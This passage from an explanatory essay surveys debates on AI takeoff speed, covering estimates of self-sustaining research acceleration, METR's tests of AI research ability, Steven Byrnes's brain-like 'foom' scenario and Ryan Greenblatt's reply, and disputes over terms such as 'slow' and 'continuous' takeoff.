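| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. But experiments may need more computing power as models grow, training data may run short, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found the evidence on these limits mixed or missing. Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper with others, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's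 approach.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They assumed that r is about 1 and that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. Reported productivity gains suggest that each extra point makes AI research about 9% more productive. The 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to about 0.35%, and later improvements keep shrinking. If each point made research 15% more productive, the improvements would stop shrinking, and a larger gain per point would accelerate progress without more staff or chips.

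They concluded that AI has not reached this threshold but may be getting closer. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose". Chan and colleagues cite a range for r that includes 1.7. At that value, instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 9%, which is where they think AI already is. The two papers measure research effort somewhat differently, so this does not mean that an explosion has begun, but it shows that the available data can exclude little.

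*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason to treat the smooth trends since 2023 as poor evidence that the self-improvement loop is still weak. In its model, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next when a reproduction number is above one. That number can pass one before anyone sees faster progress, and progress can be rapid while it remains below one.

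In a more direct test, AI models showed limited skill at AI research. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The test was hard because experts had already made this training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

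Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that part can more than double the run's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broader ones that raise economic output. If only the narrow ones accelerated, AI companies could go through something like a fast takeoff while world growth stayed at 3%, though progress inside the companies might still be continuous.

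### A new paradigm

These models mostly extend current methods. But Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work like a brain, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models will never lead to superintelligence, and that someone will eventually discover a much simpler and more powerful kind of learning that will. His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The human brain invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign.

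He thought getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, so it would seem unimportant until its makers had solved most of the hard problems. He also guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train it. Its developers would then have little need to sell early versions to pay for more chips, and the world would not go through Christiano's four-year doubling first.

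In Bostrom's formula, this is a takeoff with low recalcitrance. It doesn't need recursive self-improvement, which Byrnes thought would only shorten the last part.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt replied that a new approach would also produce a worse AI before a full AGI. He pointed to the shift in focus from programs such as MuZero, a 2019 game-playing system from DeepMind, to language models. The two kinds of system are very different, but he didn't think the shift had caused a large break in benchmark trends. He also expected many safety techniques to carry over.

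Byrnes had a good answer to the general form of this argument. He argued that the worse version matters only if something delays the better one, and he couldn't see what would. The need for computing power has been one such obstacle for language models. A method that ran on one graphics card would not face it, so the smooth progress of 2023–2026 is very weak evidence against his scenario, though it doesn't support it either. He didn't argue for his belief that language models will fall short, and he conceded that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential.

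Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. That is only an impression, and someone who feels outnumbered may overestimate the majority. His description of these people is more revealing, because it fits a working assumption. He wrote that many of them agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways, but answer every other question as if they expected no such change.

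### Dropping the word "slow"

By 2024, even people who accepted the idea of slow takeoff were annoyed by the name. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong developer, wrote that he had long taken it to mean a takeoff that lasts longer. He thought the confusion had spread partly because Christiano expected both smooth progress and a later arrival of powerful AI. Smooth progress may bring powerful AI sooner, though, as Martin had illustrated with his curve in 2020. Davidson's 2023 framework used neither "slow" nor "fast", as Astral Codex Ten noted.

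Arnold worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude they had plenty of time. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", which he had already suggested in response to Christiano's 2018 post, or "soft" and "hard". He had no objection to "continuous" but thought it had too many syllables to catch on.

The word "continuous" has caused trouble too. After Greenblatt and Byrnes disagreed about whether the move from MuZero to language models was continuous, a reader suggested that they stop using the word, and Greenblatt agreed. Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem with "recursive self-improvement", so they avoided it as a technical term and wrote about "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves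 itself without human help.
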